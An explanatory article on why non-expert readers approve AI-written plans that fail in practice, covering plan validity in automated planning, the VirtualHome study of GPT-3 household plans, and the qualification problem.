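# Human checking of AI plans by non-experts, and why accepted plans can fail in the physical world

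## What it means for a plan to work and for a person to accept it

A plan is a sequence of actions that should lead from a starting state to a goal. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write plans for household robots, boiler repairs or a day's climbing. The person who asked for the plan usually reads it before anyone acts on it, and that person is often not an expert. Such a reader can find the whole plan sensible and approve it even though it is impossible to carry out.

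Most of what researchers know about this gap comes from robotics and from automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how a program can choose actions to reach a goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces automated planning to about 1966 and the need to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. The field has an exact account of what makes a plan work. Acceptance is a much simpler notion, meaning that a person has judged the plan good enough to carry out.

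A language model produces a plan the way it produces any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next piece from everything before it until the plan is complete. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, for instance, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) asked a model how it would bring someone a can of cola, and it answered with a numbered list: find the can, pick it up, bring it over. The user approves the plan after it is written and before the first action, so they can judge it only from the text and what they already know.

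### States, actions and the domain model

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as that the mug is on the table and the fridge is closed. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A goal is also a set of facts, usually a small one, because whoever sets it cares about only a few things, such as where the mug is. The domain model describes which actions exist and the preconditions and effects of each.

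This way of writing actions down goes back to a problem-solving program for robots at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, gave every action a name, a precondition and two lists of effects: an add list of facts that become true and a delete list of facts that no longer hold. An earlier system based on logical proof had to state everything that an action left unchanged, for example that boxes stay where they are when the robot drives off. Nilsson and Fikes listed only the facts that an action affects and assumed that all others stay true. Planners still make this assumption, so if nobody wrote a side effect into the domain model, the planner works as if it does not happen.

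Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, give the standard modern definition. A planning task consists of a set of facts F, a set of actions A, an initial state I and a goal G, with I and G both subsets of F. An action a applies in a state s if the state contains all its preconditions:

Pre(a) ⊆ s

Taking the action then produces the next state:

s′ = (s ∖ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

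Applying an action removes the facts it deletes from the current state, then inserts the facts it adds. A plan a₁, …, aₙ begins in s₀ = I and, as long as each action applies, yields the states s₁, …, sₙ. The plan is executable if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, so that Pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for each i. It is valid if it is executable and the last state contains the goal, G ⊆ sₙ. Pozanco and colleagues also allow negative preconditions, which are facts that must be absent, but treating "the fridge is closed" as a fact of its own makes these unnecessary. Pozanco and colleagues use the word "plan" only for sequences that reach the goal. Here it also covers sequences that fail, as it does in everyday usage, because this subject includes failed plans.

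Checking a plan against these definitions is tedious but straightforward. The checker goes through the actions in order, compares each action's preconditions with the current state, updates the state, and checks whether the final state meets the goal. A program that does this is called a verifier. Finding a plan is much harder. Aiello and Georgievski note that even deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable (technically, polynomial) amount of memory.

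### A mug, a fridge and one hand

Suppose a one-armed robot must put a mug in a closed fridge. The example comes from a study of how well people predict whether robot plans will succeed, by Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026), in *PerceptTwin*. Their robot needs a free hand to pick something up and a free hand to open a door. To put an object into a container, it must be holding the object and the container must be open. Their skills also require the robot to be near the thing it handles, so let it stand within reach of both mug and fridge. Three actions are then enough:

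| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up mug | hand empty, mug on table | hand empty, mug on table | holding mug |
| Open fridge | hand empty, fridge closed | fridge closed | fridge open |
| Put mug in fridge | holding mug, fridge open | holding mug | mug in fridge, hand empty |

The initial state is {hand empty, mug on table, fridge closed} and the goal is {mug in fridge}. The plan that comes to mind first is probably "pick up mug, open fridge, put mug in". Its first action applies, because the initial state contains both preconditions. The rule for the next state gives

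({hand empty, mug on table, fridge closed} ∖ {hand empty, mug on table}) ∪ {holding mug} = {holding mug, fridge closed}

"Open fridge" now requires an empty hand, and "hand empty" is no longer in the state. The plan stops there, at its second step. If the robot opens the fridge first, everything goes through:

| Step | First plan | State afterwards | Repaired plan | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
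| Start | | hand empty, mug on table, fridge closed | | hand empty, mug on table, fridge closed |
| 1 | Pick up mug | holding mug, fridge closed | Open fridge | hand empty, mug on table, fridge open |
| 2 | Open fridge | fails: hand not empty | Pick up mug | holding mug, fridge open |
| 3 | Put mug in fridge | never reached | Put mug in fridge | mug in fridge, hand empty, fridge open |

The two plans contain the same three actions. The first fails at "open fridge" because the hand is already full after step 1, and no line of the plan mentions this. Someone with two hands would carry out the first plan without noticing the problem.

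The repaired plan leaves the fridge door open, but it is valid under the definition because the goal mentions only the mug. If the goal had been {mug in fridge, fridge closed}, the same three steps would still be executable but no longer valid, and the plan would need a fourth step, "close fridge". Gauthier and colleagues' robot also needs a free hand for that step, and it has one by then.

### Valid according to which domain model?

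Whether the first mug plan is valid depends on the rules used to check it. *Code Models are Zero-shot Precondition Reasoners* (Logeswaran, Sohn and colleagues, 2023) takes some of its reference preconditions from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. In ALFWorld the robot can open any container that is visible and closed, even with a full hand, so "pick up mug, open fridge, put mug in" runs to the end. Neither set of rules is correct in general, because some robots can open a fridge while holding a mug and others can't.

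A domain model can also be wrong about the robot's body and the kitchen it describes. *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025) describes a robot that tried to take a potato out of a closed fridge. Its domain model had no rule against this, so the plan was valid according to the model. A language model traced the failure to the missing precondition rather than to the robot's skills or their order. It then rewrote the pick-up action so that any furniture that can open must be open first.

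*SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs each plan through a verifier and then carries it out in a simulated home, because a plan can pass the first test and fail the second. Sometimes the system discovers that an object can't be grasped only by trying to grab it and failing. The paper's comparisons suggest how much a domain model can miss. A rival system that relies on a classical planner completed 90.1 percent of tasks in simple, unchanging scenes, but 56.3 percent when the experimenters kept introducing new requirements during the task.

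Writing more preconditions helps, but the list has no natural end. Crossing a river in a rowing boat requires oars, rowlocks that fit them, a hull without a hole, and a boat that isn't chained to the jetty. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. Aiello and Georgievski list further assumptions of the basic formalism, including that the planner knows the initial state completely, that each action has exactly one possible outcome, and that nothing changes unless an action in the plan changes it. At least two of these assumptions fail in a kitchen with a child in it, because the child can move things without the planner knowing.

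A plan is valid only according to a particular domain model. A valid plan works in the physical world if that model leaves out nothing that matters when the plan is carried out.

### Acceptance against validity

Whether someone accepts a plan depends on the person as well as the plan. Two people can read the same plan and disagree about it, and one person can change their mind overnight, but neither affects whether the plan is valid. A plan can be valid or invalid and accepted or rejected, which gives four cases.

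| | Valid | Not valid |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Boil a pan of water, lower an egg in, wait eight minutes. The cook agrees and gets a boiled egg. | Carry the sofa upstairs, turn it on the landing, take it into the bedroom. The owner agrees. The bedroom door is ten centimetres too narrow. |
| **Rejected** | Build the bookcase with every screw loose, then tighten them all once the last panel is in. The buyer takes the wobbly frame for a mistake and refuses. It would have stood. | Pour the batter into the cake tin, then line the tin with baking paper. The baker sees the problem and sends the plan back. |

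The sofa is a case of false acceptance, in which a person approves a plan that is not valid. In the bookcase example, the buyer makes the opposite mistake, rejecting a valid plan and perhaps losing an afternoon. Rejecting a valid plan is not always a mistake, because people also turn down workable plans that are slow or expensive, or because they prefer another way, and the definition of validity does not include these considerations. False acceptance is always a mistake if the person was trying to judge whether the plan would work. People also tend to discover it late, when the sofa is already on the landing.

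There is some reason to expect that people often accept plans that cannot work. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) remark that when no particular robot or program has to execute a plan, human evaluators often give the benefit of the doubt to a plausible plan that cannot be executed. They were referring to research that scored plans for kitchen chores and weddings by how reasonable they seemed. This was a passing observation about other people's evaluations, not a measurement.

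### Four kinds of failure

In the simplest failure, as with the mug, the robot reaches a step it cannot do. It has already done the earlier steps, so it is left partway through the task, in front of a closed fridge with a mug in its hand. *CAPE* (2022) sorts failures in a household simulator by the missing precondition and grades them by how much work the repair takes. Opening a closed door takes one extra action. If the robot is not holding the right object, it must first get near the object and have a hand free. A full hand takes more work still, because the robot has to work out what it is holding, walk to an empty surface and put the thing down. Human chores have preconditions too. *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring people at household tasks, defines 38 actions with preconditions. For example, slicing requires a knife and stirring requires a spoon.

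A plan can also run to its last step and still miss the goal. In one of Gauthier and colleagues' tests, the task was to put a bell pepper in a cooler, and a plan ended with the pepper on top of the cooler. Someone watching for a step that goes wrong would have seen none. To catch this failure, a checker has to know the goal and compare the final state with it. Knowing the goal is harder when the user leaves part of it unstated, for example by asking for a mug in the fridge and assuming the door will be closed afterward.

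A plan can also fail because the person or machine carrying it out lacks the tools or abilities it requires. Ahn and colleagues describe a kitchen robot whose user has spilled a drink. A language model might reasonably reply, "You could try using a vacuum cleaner", but this is useless if the kitchen has no vacuum cleaner or the robot cannot operate one. Similarly, a repair that calls for a torque wrench may be practical in a garage but not at the roadside. Formally, this is the same as the mug failure, since the action is missing from the domain model or one of its preconditions is false. It deserves separate treatment because reordering the steps will not help, and because the checker can only spot the problem by knowing the person or machine doing the work.

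Ahn and colleagues' remedy shows how different the two questions are. For each of the robot's skills, they multiplied the language model's probability that the skill was a suitable next step by a separate estimate of the probability that the robot would succeed at it from where it stood. The robot then used the skill with the highest product. This nearly doubled performance compared with systems that lacked the estimate of success. The language models of 2022 are long out of date, but a better one still could not determine from the request alone whether there is a vacuum cleaner in the cupboard.

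The last kind of failure is a plan that runs, reaches its goal and does harm. Gauthier and colleagues gave a planner the task of preparing vegetables in a scene with a person standing nearby. The planner correctly chose to slice the onion and the pepper, but a second language model, which reviewed the simulated results, flagged that the robot had used the knife within about 0.75 metres of the person. Similarly, a plan for cleaning a bathroom might get the tiles clean by mixing bleach with an acidic descaler, but fill the room with chlorine gas.

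By the strict definition these plans are valid, so approving one is not a false acceptance, and it belongs in the same cell of the table as the boiled egg. A planner's designer can change that by adding a precondition to the slicing action, such as one requiring that nobody stands within a metre. The knife plan then contains a step that cannot be done, and a verifier will catch it. This works only for harms that somebody thought of while writing the domain model. For other harms, the only safeguard may be a checker who recognizes the danger, for example because they know what bleach does.

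## Household plans that people called correct and a simulator could not run

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) had already measured the generosity that Valmeekam and colleagues noticed in human evaluators. It tested whether a language model could plan household chores using only what it had learned from text, both by showing the plans to people and by running them in a simulator. People judged the plans of GPT-3, the largest model in the study, correct 77.86 percent of the time, but the simulator could run 7.79 percent of them.

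The simulator, VirtualHome, has seven furnished homes and an agent that can perform 42 basic actions in them, such as walk, grab and open. It comes with household tasks and plans that online workers wrote for them. Huang and colleagues randomly picked 88 tasks for the test, among them "brush teeth", "get glass of milk" and "keep cats inside while door is open", and kept the other 204 as examples. Each model received one example task with its plan, then the name of a new task, and continued the text. Besides GPT-3, they tested its predecessor, GPT-2, and Codex, a related model for writing computer code.

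### How the two scores came about

Huang and colleagues measured executability by running the plans in all seven simulated homes and averaging the results over homes and tasks. A plan had to be executable in the sense defined earlier, with VirtualHome's rules as the domain model, and every step had to name an action and an object that VirtualHome recognizes. The score does not measure whether a plan achieves its goal, so a plan to wander around the house would get a perfect score.

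A program could not score whether a plan completed a chore, because people do chores in many ways and a task name like "entertain" does not specify a final state. So ten raters read the plans, mixed with human-written ones in random order, without knowing who or what had written each. They answered yes or no to whether the steps could complete the task "in any reasonable scenario". They were told that there was no correct answer and to use their first intuition, but that restating the task did not count as completing it. The correctness score is the share of yes answers across all tasks and raters.

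| Plans written by | Rated correct (%) | Executable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.25 | 39.40 |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 49.44 | 25.87 |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 64.87 | 18.07 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 77.86 | 7.79 |
| People | 70.05 | 100.00 |
| Codex, after repair | 54.88 | 78.57 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), after repair | 66.13 | 73.05 |

GPT-3's plans scored about 8 points higher than the human ones, but this is weak evidence that they were better, because the standard errors of the two scores are 6.42 and 5.44 points. The human writers were also at a disadvantage, because they had to build their plans in a graphical tool that offered only VirtualHome's actions and objects. Two of their plans run in the simulator but would not do the task well. One, for "change sheets and pillow cases", is to find a pillow, turn to it, look at it and grab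 it. The other, for "feed me", ends with eating the plate twice.

Although GPT-2 is a much weaker model than GPT-3, its plans ran five times as often. Most of its executable plans were copies of the example it was given, which was for a different task. Its plans were also shorter, averaging about four steps compared with almost ten for GPT-3, and a shorter plan has fewer preconditions to violate.

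### Why the two percentages should not be multiplied

GPT-3's correctness score (77.86 percent) and executability score (7.79 percent) can't be multiplied to find the share of its plans that were both correct and executable. The product, about 6 percent, would be right only if a plan's chance of running were unrelated to its chance of being correct. The two can be closely related, as with GPT-2's plans, which ran because they were copied without regard to the task. The correctness score is also a percentage of individual yes votes, while the executability score is a percentage of plans.

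Huang and colleagues counted a plan as correct if at least 70 percent of the raters said yes, then counted how many plans were both correct and executable. Of the 88 human-written plans, 58 (65.91 percent) were both. Multiplying the separate rates for correctness and executability would have given 70.05 percent, so multiplication gives the wrong joint figure even when every plan is executable.

The language models scored well below that figure, even after Huang and colleagues adapted the models' plans to the simulator. Larger models did somewhat better, but the joint figure rose only slowly with size.

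From the two scores, we can estimate that at least about nine in ten of the yes votes for GPT-3's plans went to plans that VirtualHome could not run. Even if every rater had said yes to every plan that ran, those votes would make up only 7.79 of the 77.86 points, leaving about 70 for plans that did not run. The figure is approximate because Huang and colleagues averaged some scores over three different example prompts and may not have rated exactly the plans they ran.

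### Repairing the plans

Huang and colleagues then tried to make the plans executable without retraining the models. They began by listing every step that VirtualHome permits, 47,522 in all, by combining each action with each object it can apply to. A second language model turned each permitted step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. It did the same for each phrase the planning model produced. The similarity between a phrase â and a permitted step a is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

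C(â, a) = f(â) · f(a) / (‖f(â)‖ ‖f(a)‖)

Here f is the embedding function. The closer C is to 1, the closer the two phrases are in meaning, so "I first walk to the bedroom", which VirtualHome cannot parse, should become "walk to bedroom".

Translating a finished plan in this way causes a problem. The model wrote step 5 on the assumption that step 4 stood as worded, and the translation may have changed step 4 into something else. The repaired system therefore translates while the plan is being written. It asks the planning model for several versions of the next step only, and chooses the permitted step with the highest value of

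C(â, a) + β · P(â)

where P(â) is the average log-probability that the planning model gave to the words of the phrase, and β sets how much this counts (0.3 in the experiments). The chosen step goes into the text, and the model continues from there. The plan ends when nothing on the list scores high enough, or when more than half of the proposed steps are empty.

The last change was to pick a new example for each task, where before the system had shown the same one every time. It searched the 204 spare tasks for the one whose name was closest in meaning to the new task. For "apply lotion" it found "shave". A similar example shows the model some of what an agent in VirtualHome can do. Without one, a model's plan for ordering a pizza may start with the agent already sitting at a computer and have it click through a restaurant's website. The closest plan a human writer could build in VirtualHome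 was to walk to the computer, switch it on and type.

With all three changes, the share of Codex's plans that could be executed rose from 18.07 to 78.57 percent. Removing translation lowered it the most, to 31.49 percent. Removing the similar example lowered it to 50.86 percent, and removing the correction during writing lowered it to 55.19 percent.

Raters judged fewer of the repaired plans correct. The share fell from 64.87 to 54.88 percent for Codex, and by slightly more for GPT-3. Huang and colleagues read the plans and found two main causes. Translation handled compound instructions badly, because no single permitted step matches "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste". Plans also tended to stop early, partly because VirtualHome lacked an action or object that the task required.

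In GPT-3's sample plan for brushing teeth, the agent originally turned on the water, put toothpaste on the brush and brushed. After the repair, it found the toothbrush, turned to it, pointed at it and washed it. The repaired plan for washing dirty dishes ended with the tap running and a plate in the agent's hand. VirtualHome permitted every step in the repaired plans, but they no longer included the chore itself. Some of the lost approval is therefore due to the simulator's small vocabulary, and the plans might have lost less approval with a richer simulator.

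### How much of the gap was physical?

Much of the 70-point gap between readers and the simulator came from wording that VirtualHome could not interpret, rather than from people's inability to tell a workable plan from an impossible one. Huang and colleagues give typical examples: a step began with "I first", mentioned "chocolate milk", which the simulator did not recognize, or used "open TV" for "switch on TV". A person would have followed any of these instructions without trouble.

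The repair raised the share of GPT-3's plans that were executable from 7.79 to 73.05 percent, without using any information about the state of the home or checking any preconditions. This is the best evidence that wording was a large part of the problem. Wording may not explain the whole gain, since the similar examples may also have taught the model useful habits, such as walking to an object before grabbing it. Still, most of GPT-3's original failures cannot count as evidence that raters overlook physical impossibility.

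Some plans did fail because a precondition was not met. *CAPE*, which graded precondition errors by how hard they are to fix, ran Huang's repaired method on 100 tasks in the seven homes and recorded 192 errors in 700 attempts. In 51 percent of the errors, the agent tried to use something it was not holding. In 10.9 percent, it was sitting down when the next action required it to stand. Another 14.6 percent were empty plans, which no reader would approve. Without the empty plans, a precondition failed in nearly a quarter of all attempts, even after the method had fixed the wording.

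GPT-3's unrepaired breakfast plan shows how easy it is to miss such a failure. The agent goes to the kitchen, finds the cereal, pours it and some milk into a bowl, goes to the living room, sits on the couch and eats. It never picks up the cereal, opens the fridge or takes the bowl out of the kitchen. A simulator will not fill in these missing actions as most people reading the plan will.

Huang and colleagues saw raters do something similar with GPT-2. Its plan for "go to sleep" was the single step "go to bed", and raters sometimes marked plans like this correct. The researchers suggest that the raters, like the model, skipped the common-sense actions, and that the scores were therefore higher than the plans deserved. The researchers noticed this while reading the output and did not count how often it happened. Their experiment was not designed to explain why readers overlook a missing step.

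The raters also could not have caught some failures, because they never saw the homes. The models had not seen them either. A rater asked about "any reasonable scenario" could truthfully say yes to a plan that failed in all seven homes, as long as it would work in some other one. Tudor, Arias and Gupta (2025), in *VECSR*, describe a home where the only food is raw chicken. A plan to put "food" on a plate and eat it would be dangerous there, although it is sensible in most kitchens, and nobody could tell from the plan alone whether it was safe.

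The raters judged whether a plan was plausible in general, not whether it was valid in a particular home. Many of the plans they approved would have worked for a person who understood ordinary English. So although nine in ten yes votes went to plans VirtualHome could not run, that figure is not a rate of false acceptance.

### Giving the planner the home, and the raters the failure

If a plan fails because the model has no information about the home, describing the home to it should help. Gramopadhye and Szafir (2022), in *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*, extended Huang's method in this way. Their system chose its example plan from a home with similar contents and replaced every object name with the name of an object in the home, preferring the nearest if there were several. On 100 test tasks, executability rose from 16.4 to 50.8 percent. Most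 of the gain came from matching names to objects in the home, which alone raised executability to 43.9 percent.

These percentages are not comparable with Huang's. Gramopadhye and Szafir counted the share of steps that ran before a plan failed, so a ten-step plan that breaks at step 6 scores 50 percent instead of the zero it would get under Huang's measure. They also used a version of GPT-2 as the planner. They measured "correctness" as the overlap between the changes a plan made to the home and the changes a human-written plan made. This overlap rose from 33.3 to 49.0 percent, but no people rated the plans, so we can't tell from it whether a human reader would have noticed the difference.

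*CAPE* left the planner uninformed until a step failed. The system then asked the language model for a corrective action, sometimes giving the cause of the failure and sometimes reporting only that the task had failed. Reporting only the failure raised executability from 72.5 percent for Huang's method to 97.6 percent, and adding the cause brought it to 98.3 percent.

The change in what the raters saw matters more for judging people's approval. Huang's raters read each plan to the end, including any steps that the agent could never have reached. In *CAPE*, five raters per task read each plan only as far as it had run. If the agent got stuck at step 4, they saw the first three steps and judged whether those completed the task. Running the plan in the simulator had already revealed the failure, so the raters no longer had to notice it.

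Huang's method scored 38.15 percent correct under these conditions, with 72.52 percent of plans executable. In the original study, repaired GPT-3 scored 66.13 percent correct at almost the same executability. The hidden steps cannot quite explain the whole 28-point difference. Cutting plans short affected only the 27.5 percent that failed, so it could lower the score by about 27.5 points at most, and only if every one of those plans went from full approval to full rejection. *CAPE* also used a different version of GPT-3, other tasks and other raters, which must account for some of the drop. Its raters did not agree especially well with each other on Huang's plans, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

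### Executability is not enough either

A plan that runs can still fail to do its task. *CAPE* tested the method of Ahn and colleagues, which weighs a language model's suggestions by the robot's chance of success, and gave it perfect information about which actions were possible at each moment. All of its plans ran, but raters judged only 28.89 percent of them correct. The method chose from the actions that were possible right away, and often passed over the one that would have made the necessary next action possible. *CAPE*'s own best version was 96.29 percent executable and 49.63 percent correct. On a real one-armed robot, with six tasks in two settings each, every plan ran and raters judged half of them correct.

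Zelikman, Huang (a different Huang) and colleagues (2022) use this to argue against relying on executability in *Parsel*. They argue that executability is easy to check, but correctness is hard to check because a realistic task can be done in many valid ways. Their system breaks a task into smaller parts and uses VirtualHome to discard plans that do not run. They asked 20 people to rank only executable plans, some from their system and some from a method like the earlier Huang's. People found the *Parsel* plans more accurate in 69 percent of the comparisons. An executability score would have shown no difference, since all the plans could run.

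The objection is correct about what executability leaves out, but the raters still cannot replace the simulator. Zelikman and colleagues could trust their raters to compare plans for accuracy because a program had already removed the plans that could not run. Huang's raters judged plans that had not been filtered this way, and they gave their highest scores to the plans that ran least often. The 69 percent figure also compares two systems, and either could win with a plan that does not finish the job.

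A program can also check whether a plan achieves its goal, if somebody writes the goal down. *Tree-Planner* (2023), which compares its results with Huang's method, uses 71 VirtualHome tasks with explicit goal conditions and measures how many of those conditions a plan meets. This comes close to the formal definition of validity. Huang and colleagues considered comparing final states but decided against it, because it requires a fixed starting state for every task and their tasks were too open-ended for that. One of the 88 tasks, "decorate it", is harder to turn into a set of facts than "put the mug in the fridge".

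GPT-3 and Codex are obsolete, and their scores do not show how often a current model's plans fail. Both of Huang's measures remain in use, and in 2025 Tudor and colleagues used them to compare GPT-4o with a planner that reasons by explicit logical rules. The 2022 result is still relevant because it shows that a plan's rating can rise while its chance of running falls, or the reverse. GPT-3's fluent, detailed plans won more approval than GPT-2's but ran less often, and the repair that made them run lowered their approval. A better model may well do better on both measures, but a reader who sees only the text cannot tell whether it does.

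It is hard to tell from these experiments whether ordinary users would do better than Huang's raters. Someone who asks for a plan for their own kitchen knows where the milk is and has more reason to read carefully than a paid stranger told to go with their first intuition. But they may still not notice that the plan leaves out a step, such as carrying the bowl to the couch.

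## Why a plan can read well and fail

Plans written by language models may invite mistakes like overlooking a bowl that never leaves the kitchen. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies planning, made this argument in a 2023 column for *Communications of the ACM*. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues give the fullest version in *Position* (2024).

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that planning takes both knowledge of actions and the ability to assemble that knowledge into steps that do not undo one another. Language models pick up the knowledge from text much more readily than the ability to assemble it. A lay reader mostly judges the knowledge in a plan, so the plan can look reasonable and still fail when somebody carries it out. Kambhampati and colleagues never quite state this claim about what readers judge, but their conclusion depends on it.

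### Knowledge and assembly

Knowledge here means the available actions with their preconditions and effects, the usual ways of breaking a job into parts, and plans that worked before. Assembly means combining these so that the parts of the job don't interfere with each other or compete for the same resource, such as the one-armed robot's hand. Someone could know everything about picking up mugs and opening fridges and still put the two in the wrong order.

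Their example of a plan that consists only of knowledge is a wedding plan. A model asked for one might list a venue, a caterer, a guest list and invitations, all of which belong in a wedding. Someone who doesn't intend to carry out the plan can easily mistake it for a complete one. A couple who tried to follow it would find that the invitations must give the venue's address, the venue wants the number of guests before it confirms the booking, and the number depends on the replies to the invitations. Real couples get around this by guessing the number, so they do the assembly themselves.

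Kambhampati and colleagues examined several papers that claimed language models could plan, and concluded that the tests often hid this weakness. Some tests gave the model one subgoal at a time, so subgoals couldn't conflict. In others, a person kept correcting the plan until it worked. Others took place in worlds that Kambhampati and colleagues call forgiving and "ergodic", where an agent can recover from almost any wrong move. They count ALFWorld, the household simulation mentioned earlier, among these. An agent that opens the wrong drawer there can open another, but someone who cuts a kitchen worktop ten centimetres too short has to buy a new one.

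Experiments also pointed to conflicts between actions as the problem. When researchers relaxed the rules of their test problems so that actions no longer interfered with one another, the models produced executable plans more often.

Kambhampati's group disguised the names of the actions and objects to test whether the models were assembling plans or recalling them. The change makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses only the rules. GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 block-stacking problems with the ordinary names, but only 26 with the disguised names. Kambhampati concluded that the models reconstruct plans approximately from text they have seen, which he calls "approximate retrieval".

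He concedes that retrieval is sometimes enough. If a model has seen a case nearly the same as the new one, someone has already done the assembly. This may cover many everyday requests, such as how to boil an egg. Retrieval helps less when the old plan depended on something that is different this time, and the reader may not know what it depended on.

### Newer models, with the rules supplied

Models have improved at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning problems and checked every answer with a verifier. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best classical planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names.

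The result with random strings most damages Kambhampati's argument, because GPT-4 had failed when the names were disguised. Recall may still have helped Gemini, since its written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight types of problem despite the disguise. But it never recognized the other four, and on those it solved only seven fewer problems in total than with the real names.

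Kambhampati and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for doubt. A language model takes the same time to produce each piece of text however hard the question is, so they argued that it could not be doing principled reasoning, which takes longer on harder problems. Newer models can spend longer on a problem by writing out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Gemini wrote much more of it when the names were disguised. Kambhampati and colleagues had anticipated this reply, and said that asking for step-by-step reasoning changes the original question. They may be right, but this matters little to a user, who only needs the final plan to work.

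*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still describes the planning ability of language models as contested, though it draws largely on failures of earlier models. The strongest models can now assemble a plan, at least when the rules are written down for them.

Each prompt in Corrêa and colleagues' tests included the rules as a complete domain model, along with the full initial state and the goal. A person who asks how to move a sofa supplies one sentence, so the AI must work out which actions are possible, what they require and what the house is like. Even if it assembles the steps well, the plan can fail because nobody mentioned the width of a door. Kambhampati treated knowledge as the part of planning that models were good at. That is fair for general knowledge about sofas and doors, but a model can't learn about this particular door from text written by other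 people.

Assembly may also consist of more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, a group unrelated to the VirtualHome study, gave smaller open models 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some asked whether an action was possible now or what it would change. Others asked whether a state could be reached at all, or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. The statistical model that best fitted the answers assigned each language model i two separate abilities, θᵢ₁ and θᵢ₂, and each question j two difficulties, bⱼ₁ and bⱼ₂. The probability of a correct answer was

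pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) · σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two probabilities are multiplied together, a model that is weak in one ability cannot compensate with the other. Judging the next action improved with larger models and longer reasoning, while judging what could be reached hardly improved.

The sofa plan fails in the second way if no route through the house is wide enough. A model that is good at checking each step might keep proposing sensible steps toward a bedroom the sofa can't reach. But the study only tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may not have this weakness.

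The claim about readers is the least well supported part of the argument. Lay people do notice some conflicts between steps, such as a recipe that puts the batter in the tin before the baking paper. Kambhampati's illustration, a news report about disappointed buyers of AI-generated travel guides, doesn't establish the claim, because a guidebook can disappoint buyers by getting its facts wrong.

There is still good reason to expect readers to judge a plan's knowledge (whether it has the right steps) more easily than its assembly (whether the steps work together). They can tell whether a step belongs in a wedding plan by reading that step alone. To find a conflict, they must either track the state after every step, as a verifier does, or compare steps with one another. A plan of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is 6 for a four-step plan and 45 for a ten-step plan. A familiar task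 is easier to check because the reader already knows which pairs cause trouble. In an unfamiliar task, the reader may not know which steps to compare, so every step can look right even when some of them conflict.

### What readers take for granted

Even a reader who compared every pair of steps would miss a precondition that nobody had written down. The list of preconditions is endless, a difficulty called the qualification problem. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, ran into it when he tried to give programs common sense in the form of logical statements. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) is the original source for the problem and for the earlier example of the rowing boat with its oars and rowlocks.

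He illustrates this with a puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a boat that seats two. An uncooperative solver suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. When told the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, and if those problems are ruled out too, he raises the possibility of a sea monster.

People normally avoid this by assuming that a boat will get them across unless something prevents it, and that nothing prevents it unless they have reason to think so. McCarthy turned the habit into a formal rule, called circumscription. Let P(x) mean that x prevents the crossing, and let A(P) be everything known about the situation. Then for any Φ,

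[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

Φ is a guess at the complete list of obstacles. Under the rule, if the list fits the known facts and everything on it really is an obstacle, then there are no other obstacles. When the known facts include no obstacle, an empty list fits, so we can conclude that the boat can cross. If someone then reports a leak, the empty list no longer fits, and we can no longer draw that conclusion. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion.

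McCarthy thought that people and programs had to reason in roughly this way to get anything done, but he distinguished puzzles from life. In a puzzle, everything that matters is in the statement or follows from common knowledge, so the conclusion is safe. On a real riverbank, the same conclusion is only a conjecture. By this standard, moving a sofa on a staircase is a real-life problem, while Corrêa and colleagues' test problems are puzzles, because nothing outside the files can stop a plan from working.

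McCarthy also observed that people usually don't weigh the probability of a missing bridge or a sea monster, because the possibility never enters their minds. This limits what we can learn by asking a checker how confident they are, since they can't account for an obstacle they haven't thought of.

People who read a plan make this kind of assumption about the steps themselves. Instructions written for people leave out what the reader can be expected to fill in, and most of us fill it in without noticing, as the raters who accepted "go to bed" probably did. This is harmless if whoever carries out the plan fills in the same gaps, but a robot may not, and a person may not either. For example, "bleed the radiator" is one step for a plumber but several for someone who has never done it, starting with finding the right key.

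Readers are also likely to imagine carrying out the plan with their own body, which is why a person with two hands accepts the mug plan. Imagining a plan this way can also mislead people about work done by humans. A plan to hold a shelf level against the wall, mark the holes and drill them sounds fine, but the person doing it needs one hand for the shelf, one for the spirit level and a third for the pencil.

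The person checking a plan may know little about the current state of the place, even in their own home. For example, a plan for replacing a tap starts by turning off the water at the stopcock. The owner knows where the stopcock is and approves the plan, but doesn't know that the valve has seized because nobody has turned it for twenty years. The model has no information about this either, so someone has to try the stopcock to discover the problem, however carefully the plan is written and read.

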